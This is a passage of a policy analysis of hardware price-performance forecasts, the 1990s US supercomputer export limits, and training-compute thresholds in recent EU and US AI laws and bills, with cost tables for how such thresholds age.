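To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates, using only the five preceding yearly changes in cost. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to chemicals and beer. The formula predicted the size of the errors well, and errors from different technologies and horizons followed one common distribution. The fit required a correction because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 ×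 the rate of improvement.

For AI chips, a record of 15 yearly changes and growth of 40% a year, the rate for the graphics chips AI researchers used from 2006 to 2021, is a reasonable basis. The rate of improvement is then ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, and K ≈ 0.28. This gives the following improvements in price-performance:

| | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 5.4× | 29× |
| 50% band | 3.3× to 8.9× | 13× to 64× |
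| 90% band | 1.5× to 19× | 3.9× to 220× |
| Allowance either way (90%) | factor of 3.6 | factor of 7.5 |

The faster rate of 49% a year gives 7.3× over five years and 54× over ten. Both figures fall inside the 50% bands, so the choice between the two rates matters less than the uncertainty in either. The 2001 clock-speed forecast, which was too high by a factor of seven after 15 years, would not have been extraordinary by this standard. If shocks carry over as much as they did for transistors, the allowances rise to factors of about 4 and 10.

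The band may still be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop, though Farmer and Lafond report that their results do not depend much on which technologies they include. The memory shortage of 2026 is also hard to fit into the model. For DRAM, they estimate that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.45 a year, with a K of 0.38, so a fourfold rise in one year is nearly five standard errors away from the forecast. Under the model, a rise this large would happen less than once in ten thousand years.

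But the method has a known error rate, which expert forecasts usually lack. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the US by a factor of about three.

### How far a timeline moves if hardware progress halves

A timeline depends on effective compute, so the effect of slower hardware depends on how fast everything else grows. Halving progress here means that price-performance doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 1.7, or grows by 22% a year instead of 49%. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would take:

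| Spending per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Hardware at 49% | Hardware at 22% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 3× | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 2 months |
| constant | 3× | 4.6 years | 5.3 years | 9 months |
| constant | 1.3× | 10.4 years | 15.0 years | 4.5 years |
| constant | none | 17.3 years | 34.6 years | 17 years |

At today's growth rates, halving the rate of hardware progress hardly changes a timeline. It matters only when spending has stopped growing and algorithmic progress is slow. The rows also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to hardware, which is optimistic because researchers need compute for experiments.

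The argument for expecting little delay is that developers have for years made up for limited hardware progress by spending more. Epoch AI attributes most of the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute since 2010 to spending. If hardware improved at half its usual pace, spending would have to grow about 4.3-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold to keep compute growing fivefold a year. After four years, spending would be 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been, which is a lot of money but less than one year's normal growth.

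Substitution has limits, however. Training time has contributed about a third of past growth, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would make little economic sense. An essay in Asterisk magazine argues that if time limits developers more than money does, compute can grow only through faster chips or more of them. More chips need more power and buildings, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Money also buys less when supply is short, as the memory shortage showed.

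Spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long. *AI and Compute*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extended the trend in compute and found that the cost would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, whether compute per dollar doubled every four years or every two. The pace of hardware improvement therefore made only a small difference to the date.

Cotra assumed that one project could spend at most 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, or about $300 billion for the US today. Starting from her 2025 figure of $1 billion per training run, spending would reach that limit in about 4.6 years if it grew 3.5-fold a year. If hardware improved half as fast and developers spent more to make up for it, they would reach the limit in 3.9 years. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, and the lower rows of the table would apply.

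## US export limits on fast computers in the 1990s

Forecasters can correct an estimate of AI computing power as soon as new data come out, but a government that has set a computer speed threshold in a rule has to revise the rule, and ordinary hardware may pass the threshold in the meantime. The US had this problem throughout the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. Between 1991 and 2002 it set eight successive limits, and the last was almost a thousand times as high as the first.

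The controls date from the Cold War. In 1949 the US and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Eastern Bloc. Officials worried that fast computers would help with nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking and hunting submarines. In 1984 the US began coordinating its supercomputer exports with Japan, the only other major producer. The two governments controlled about ten machines by name until 1991, when they replaced the list with a performance threshold.

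### Composite theoretical performance

The number was a machine's composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation has two steps. For each processor:

performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length / 96)

Word length is the number of bits in each number the processor handles, so a 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. The performance of the whole machine is the sum over its processors, with a discount on the extra ones because processors that work together lose some time. (The current US limits on AI chips also adjust for the number of bits.)

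One processor of a Cray C90, a leading supercomputer of the early 1990s, scored 1,437 MTOPS. The full 16-processor machine scored 21,125, about 8% less than 16 times the single-processor score. A regulator could calculate these scores from hardware specifications, without running any software, and could use the same formula for a workstation and a supercomputer. The formula took little account of memory or of the links between processors, so two machines with the same score could perform very differently on real programs.

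### A limit between two bounds

By 1995 the government wanted a repeatable way to choose the limit, and the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It started from three conditions that any such control has to meet: some important military work needs very fast computers, hostile countries are capable of doing that work, and the government can keep the computers from them.

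The third condition gives a lower bound, the speed of the fastest computer that a foreign buyer can get whatever the rules are. Computers are harder to control when they are small and cheap, sold by dealers, in use by the thousands, and upgradable by their owners. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with 18 for $1.2 million. A buyer could get the small version, which needed no licence, and add processors later without the company's help.

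Goodman and colleagues assumed that a machine can no longer be controlled about two years after it first ships, once many are installed and a second-hand market has developed. Their forecast for 1997 therefore relied on machines that were coming onto the market as they wrote. They put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, which is growth of about 35% a year, and expected it to exceed 16,000 before 2000.

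The upper bound is the lowest speed that any remaining important military use requires. To find it, the researchers asked engineers for the slowest computer on which they could still do their work, a question few of them had considered. Some uses, such as processing radar and acoustic signals, needed about 7,000 MTOPS. Others, such as military weather forecasting, needed 10,000 or more. Designing a basic nuclear weapon and doing standard kinds of code-breaking no longer needed a controllable computer, although officials still cited them as the main reasons for the controls.

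In mid-1995 a sensible limit therefore lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The time such a range stays open depends on its width and on how fast the lower bound rises:

years = ln(upper bound / lower bound) / ln(1 + yearly growth)

Growth from 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS at 35% a year takes ln(7,000 / 4,200) / ln(1.35) ≈ 1.7 years, so even a limit at the top of the range would have been out of date by early 1997. A limit at the next group of uses, 10,000 MTOPS, would have lasted about a year longer. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least every 12 months, and doubted that detailed projections would hold for much longer than that.

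MTOPS ratings were also too imprecise for so narrow a range. Officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, which is more than the gap between the bounds.

The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find a very important military use that a hostile country would probably pursue and that controls could seriously delay.

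### Eight limits in eleven years

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. The dispute was over the limits for tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the tier 3 limits from 1996 on and, for earlier years, the general definition of a supercomputer. Most of the limits come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). Dates from 1999 on are announcement dates.

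| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | When ordinary machines reached it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | by February 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | about 1993 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | about 1995; beyond control in 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | autumn 2000 at the latest |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | autumn 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | no clear date for single machines; clusters by May 1999 |
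| January 2001 | 85,000 | no clear date |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | not by August 2002 |

Workstations passed the 195 MTOPS limit so quickly that their makers became subject to rules written for supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations now exceeded them. The administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS that September, but it had to negotiate with Japan and settled on 1,500. If the two-year rule is right, machines nearly three times as fast were on sale by the time this limit took effect.

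The 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000, was at the top of the range in the 1995 study. For military buyers the government chose 2,000, less than half the speed that Goodman and colleagues had judged uncontrollable in that study. They had also said that a low limit might still be useful to trigger a closer look at individual sales.

In practice, the exporter had to judge whether a customer was military. In 1997 several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. Russia agreed to move 16 IBM machines out of one laboratory only after two years of negotiations. Congress responded to the shipments with a law requiring exporters to notify the government before any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and any of four departments could then demand a licence. The law also required the President to report to Congress to justify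 each increase in that threshold.

In a 1998 press release, which Young (1998) reposted in *HPC Report*, the Commerce Department said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, since the study had expected about 7,500 MTOPS by then.

From 2000 the government relied on short-term industry forecasts. It based the 28,000 MTOPS limit on chip makers' plans for about the next six months. The chip makers expected a new 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn, which would give a four-processor machine about 24,000, and an eight-processor machine of 26,000 in early 2001. The government set the limit slightly above that. At 35% a year, the 1995 forecast would have reached about 20,000 by late 2000, so it was roughly right for single machines, although it counted only machines that had been on sale for two years.

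The same method failed in 2002. The government set the 190,000 limit on the assumption that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common. According to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, Congress's auditors later found that this "has not materialized". Only one of the ten companies they surveyed had such a machine, and the chip's largest backer sold nothing with more than 16 of the processors. The auditors thought the government had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations and computer makers, which had an interest in a high limit.

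The export limit was too low for most of the 1990s because officials took years to raise it, and too high in 2002 because they raised it in anticipation of a product that few companies built.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

All eight limits applied to single machines, but a buyer could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem, using commercial networking equipment and free software. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, criticized the controls in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The report states that a Commerce advisory committee knew by May 1999 of clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the limit that the President set more than a year later. Linking the computers added only 10–30% to their cost, and at least one research centre in India, a tier 3 country,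 had built such a cluster.

In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues anticipated this problem. They accepted that most clusters were impossible to control, but thought clusters should not determine the lower bound. The networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside a parallel computer, so clusters did well only on problems that split into nearly independent parts. In the tests the study cites, most programs sped up on 8–12 linked machines and gained little from more. Growth of 35% a year implies a lower bound of about 14,000 MTOPS in mid-1999, so if clusters count, the forecast was too low by a factor of five after four years.

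Whether clusters should count toward the limits depends on the work they do. The MTOPS formula had no approved way to rate a cluster, and multiplying one machine's score by the number of machines ignores the time they spend exchanging results. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Some military problems cannot be split among machines, and for those a limit on single machines still had some effect. But Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, concluded that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security", and its staff probably knew better than anyone what a weapons designer could do with one.

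GAO also criticised how the administration justified its increases. By law, the President's report had to cover every military use that became possible at the new level. The August 2000 report mentioned 22, although the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 report also did not assess what any of the 22 would mean for US security.

The Commerce and Defense Departments largely agreed with GAO about clusters and the weakness of MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the question, but gave GAO no documents to show it. Commerce argued that the best protection was to make sure the US military always had better computers. Defense said that computing helps with almost every military activity and that much of this work runs on almost any computer. That is a reasonable defence of the short list of uses,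 but also an argument against having a limit.

Computer makers said the rules cost them sales and let foreign rivals take the market, leaving them with less money for research. The figures for China suggest that the direct loss was small by 2004. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, US companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China that year, and licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software totalled $35 million. But the applications do not include sales that companies never attempted.

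In January 2001 Clinton said that he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but that the 1998 defence act obliged him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the act.

### What late revisions cost

Ordinary computers passed the 195 limit about a year before the government raised it. The 1,500 limit was out of date for the whole two years it was in force. According to the forecast behind the 7,000 limit, it would be useful for about a year, but it stayed in force for three and a half. The next three limits lasted five to seven months each.

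Even with the frequent revisions of 2000, hardware was improving faster than the legal procedure could raise the limits. In August 2000 Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS at once, but the level at which exporters had to give advance notice could rise only 180 days after his report to Congress. The notice level rose from 12,500 to 28,000 on 26 February 2001. By then Clinton had already ordered the licence limit raised to 85,000, so the new notice level was already out of date when it took effect.

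Late revisions to the limits used up officials' time. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* refers to 938 proposed exports that companies had to report. The law also required officials to inspect the machines after delivery, and in January 2002 about 700 of these inspections had still not been done. Some were for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

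Each increase in the limit also loosened control over computers with military uses. The 1998 study listed 47 military uses that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 revision released to civilian buyers. This probably overstates the loss of control, because the list records the machines that Americans had used for each task, which were often faster than the task required. Clusters had also already made some of that computing power available.

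A limit that rose automatically would have avoided much of the delay. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, in the year the US and Japan agreed on 195. Nine years later, GAO's list of options included two ways to do it:

- Every six months, officials would check which US processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of the speed of one of them.
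- Exporters would need a licence only for machines fast enough for a place on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, or in some higher part of it.

Critics doubted that sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that an index based on sales has nothing to do with national security. The official was right, but the limits the government set also followed the market, usually several years late. An index also would not have helped against clusters.

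### Adjusted peak performance

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board (a Pentagon advisory body) and the think tank CSIS had called for dropping MTOPS. The measure depended mostly on clock speed and gave different ratings to machines that performed equally well. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that had replaced CoCom, agreed on a new measure. The US adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

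Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over processors of (operations per tick × clock speed × weight)

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A machine with 100 non-vector processors that each perform four operations per clock cycle at 3 GHz has a peak speed of 1.2 trillion FLOP/s and an APP of 0.36 WT. A vector machine with the same peak speed has an APP of 1.08 WT.

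The new formula, APP, was simpler, and its weights roughly separated machines that anyone could assemble from those that only a few companies made. A Defense Department official had told GAO that the computers worth controlling were those for problems that cannot be split across a cluster. These had specialised processors and very fast access to memory, and buyers worldwide took about 300 a year. However, APP did not measure memory speed directly, and it still rated only single machines.

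The APP limit also needed revising as often as the limit under the old measure did. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it in December 2009, but the 1998 defence act still required the President to justify the increase to Congress. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, he sent Congress his report in February 2011, 14 months later. At 35% a year, the lower bound would have risen by about 40% in that time.

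## Laws that set a training-compute threshold

Since 2023, governments have written training-compute thresholds into rules on AI models. These thresholds resemble the export limits of the 1990s, but they apply to the compute used to train a model instead of the speed of a single machine. A developer whose model passes the threshold has to test the model, publish documents about it or report accidents. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in most US laws and bills. Training runs are outgrowing these thresholds, as ordinary computers outgrew the export limits, although better hardware accounts for less of the growth this time.

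### The thresholds and what they trigger

The 10²⁶ figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it did in safety tests. The department could change the threshold but had not done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The figure remained in use because US bills took their high thresholds from the order, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

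The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the duty to notify can start at the planning stage, because developers set aside computing power long before training begins.

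Developers can contest the presumption that a model poses systemic risk by showing from its capabilities that it does not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

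The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that added two smaller numbers:

- A model usually counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP if it can generate language, images or video, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The draft had used 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes.
- A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

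California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to large companies with large models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out.

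New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

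### Who may change the number

The EU has the most flexible procedure. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in April 2026.

In California only the legislature can change the compute threshold. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed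 to evolve", but the recommendations are not binding. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year. A draft of the current law let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

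New York changed which developers its frontier AI law covers before the law took effect. The original act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in computing costs on one model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act replaced these spending thresholds with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

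### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal bills also use compute, and they differ mainly in who could change the number.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts AI developers into three tiers. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations puts a developer in the lowest tier. The next tier requires at least $1 billion of AI development spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, and the top tier raises those amounts to $10 billion and $5 billion. A new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of hardware, algorithms and inflation, and could raise them but not lower them. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill was in committee in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), and one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since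 revised it.

An earlier Senate bill also uses 10²⁶ but would require a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The old computer limits were easier to change, since the President could raise them after reporting to Congress. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, combines 10²⁶ with a minimum revenue even for its lowest tier (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

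Two proposals use thresholds other than 10²⁶ operations. James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. A draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

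The draft SAFE AI Act would go beyond thresholds by letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the inputs to their development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Compute is one of those inputs, so the Act could lead to a limit on how fast compute grows instead of a fixed level.

### What the number stands for

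Computation is not harmful in itself, so a compute threshold is always a proxy for something else. In the EU it is a proxy for capability, since the law presumes that models above the threshold have "high-impact capabilities". In California it is also a proxy for the developer's size. The legislature said in its findings that it aimed to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies". The $100 million bill uses cost directly.

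Hardware progress affects these three meanings differently. Training the same model on the same data with cheaper chips takes the same number of operations and produces the same capabilities, but it costs less, so smaller companies can afford it. A threshold meant to identify expensive models or large developers therefore goes out of date as hardware improves.

### The cost of reaching a threshold

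The cost of a training run that just reaches a threshold T, t years from now, is

cost = T / (P × 2^(t/d))

where P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys today and d is the number of years that price-performance takes to double.

A reasonable value of P for 2026 is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The earlier H100 example gave 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the chips alone, and the gains from newer chips roughly offset the cost of servers, buildings and electricity. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 at about $5.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to a similar 6 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. P could still be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out the cost of staff, experiments and failed runs.

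With P = 10¹⁸, the costs are:

| | d = 2 years | d = 4 years | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 2036 | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
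| 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036 | $3 million | $18 million | $100 million |

If price-performance doubles every d years, the cost of a fixed amount of training compute falls tenfold in d × log₂(10) years. That is 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years, 13.3 years if it is four, and never if hardware stops improving. With a two-year doubling time, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost in mid-2033 what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs now.

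A well-funded start-up can already afford a $10 million training run at 10²⁵, so Sacks's objection to that threshold does not depend on hardware. Reaching the EU's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models costs about $100,000.

Under the 90% band worked out earlier (a 1.5-fold to 19-fold improvement over five years), a training run that costs $100 million today could cost anywhere from $5 million to $67 million in 2031. A legislature that wanted to set a threshold now to match a $100 million run in 2031 would have to choose a number between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations.

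The way these laws count operations adds another source of error. Unlike the export formulas of the 1990s, the California and New York laws count every operation equally, regardless of how many bits its numbers have. Nvidia's Blackwell chip performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second. If developers learn to train well in 8 bits, the cost of reaching 10²⁶ operations will halve even on the same chips.

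### How many models have passed

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The first known models above 10²⁶ FLOP came out in early 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts estimated that only a few models, none of them DeepSeek's, had passed that level by October 2025.

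*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts 103–306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45–148 above 10²⁶, both as 90% intervals. If developers kept releasing two models a month above 10²⁵ after June 2025, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, so the lower end of the forecast requires almost no acceleration. For 10²⁶, the lower end requires slightly more than one new model a month after October 2025. Epoch AI forecast about 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The count of "a few" in October 2025 is consistent with that forecast or slightly below it.

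This is a weak test. The forecasts were only months old when the analysts made their counts, and the counts are estimates, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. If the estimate for one model is off by a factor of two, that model can be counted on the wrong side of the threshold.

Hardware explains little of the growth in these counts. The training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold falls another factor of ten behind the largest run every 17 months. If hardware stopped improving and spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, this would take 22 months. Lawmakers would therefore gain about five months for each factor of ten, even though such a halt would be worse than anything the roadmap committees experienced with density.

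### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) give the best-known defence of these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so regulators can act before the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure, and a threshold spares small developers because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler want compute used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They do not think it measures risk well enough to decide which precautions a developer should take.

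The EU's presumption, which developers can contest, is close to this design. Such a filter can include too many models, because an examination can clear the harmless ones, but it should not miss dangerous ones, because nobody examines them afterwards. This is a reason to set the threshold below one's best estimate of where the danger starts.

Sara Hooker (2024), then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and techniques applied after training can make small models very capable. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many parameters, a year after Falcon's release. When she wrote, no public model had passed 10²⁶ operations, so that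 threshold rested on a guess about future models. If governments use compute anyway, she recommends adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Her example shows that a fixed threshold will miss later models that fall below it but are as capable as earlier models above it. But the models trained with the most compute at any given time still tend to be among the most capable, so the threshold can catch new capabilities when they first appear. Whether this is enough depends on what happens as those capabilities spread.

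In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. More people can afford a given level of capability (the access effect), and leading developers can build better models (the performance effect). The largest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

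On this view, a threshold near the frontier gives early warning, and it makes sense to raise it as the leading developers advance. That holds only if governments use the warning and defences exist by the time a start-up can train an equally capable model. Without defences, the later models are as dangerous as the first and more numerous.

### Better algorithms and computing after training

A capability threshold also goes wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with hardware.

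The largest is algorithmic progress, which has recently reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. Suppose that this continues for four years. A model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2030, well below even the EU's threshold. The cost of training it would fall from $100 million to:

- $25 million with better hardware alone (d = 2 years)
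- $1.2 million with better algorithms alone
- $0.3 million with both

Even with no hardware progress, the model would cost about a million dollars. A threshold meant to track capability would therefore have to fall by two-thirds every year, while one meant to spare small companies would have to rise, so a single number can't serve both purposes. The FRONTIER Act's criterion is catastrophic risk, which might call for a lower number as algorithms improve, but the July text allows only increases. California's legislature did not solve the problem, but it did find that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks later, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

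Training-compute thresholds can also miss improvements made after the main training run. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning and giving models access to tools. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ and still fall below the American threshold. The fine-tuning would also fall far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifications.

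The California law and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have become a larger part of training, but not the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem. Developers can now improve results by letting a model reason for longer, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an older and less capable model, so a regulator using training compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

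### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

The table compares five rules that all start at 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million in 2026. It gives the 2030 cost of the smallest training run each rule would cover in three scenarios: hardware stalls as clock speed did, price-performance doubles every two years, or price-performance doubles every year. For the reviewed threshold, it gives the cost just before a revision takes effect.

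| Rule | Hardware stalls | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ | $100 million | $25 million | $6 million |
| Reviewed, last set 2.5 years ago | $100 million | $42 million | $18 million |
| Rises 41% a year by law | $400 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| Follows measured price-performance | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 million spending test | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

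Under the FRONTIER Act's review schedule, a threshold could stay unchanged for about 2.5 years, which is the two years between reviews plus 180 days' notice. At today's pace of hardware progress, reviews on that schedule would keep the cost of a training run at the threshold roughly steady. They would not keep the threshold near the frontier, because the largest training runs could grow more than 50-fold in that time if they grow 5-fold a year (5^2.5 ≈ 56). The record of the 1990s suggests that officials will also be late. But officials might notice a stall in hardware progress and leave the threshold alone, which an automatic rule cannot always do.

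A law could raise the threshold by a fixed percentage each year or in line with measured price-performance. A fixed percentage assumes that a trend will continue, but a limit that rose with the 2001 clock speed forecast would have been seven times too high by 2016. A measured index avoids this problem because it follows actual changes in price-performance.

However, officials would have to choose which chips to include in an index. Epoch AI's estimates of yearly progress range from 26% to 49%, depending on the chips and period, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would rise to between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ by 2030. The index would also have to be able to fall, or the threshold would be too high if a shortage like the one in memory chips raised the price of computing.

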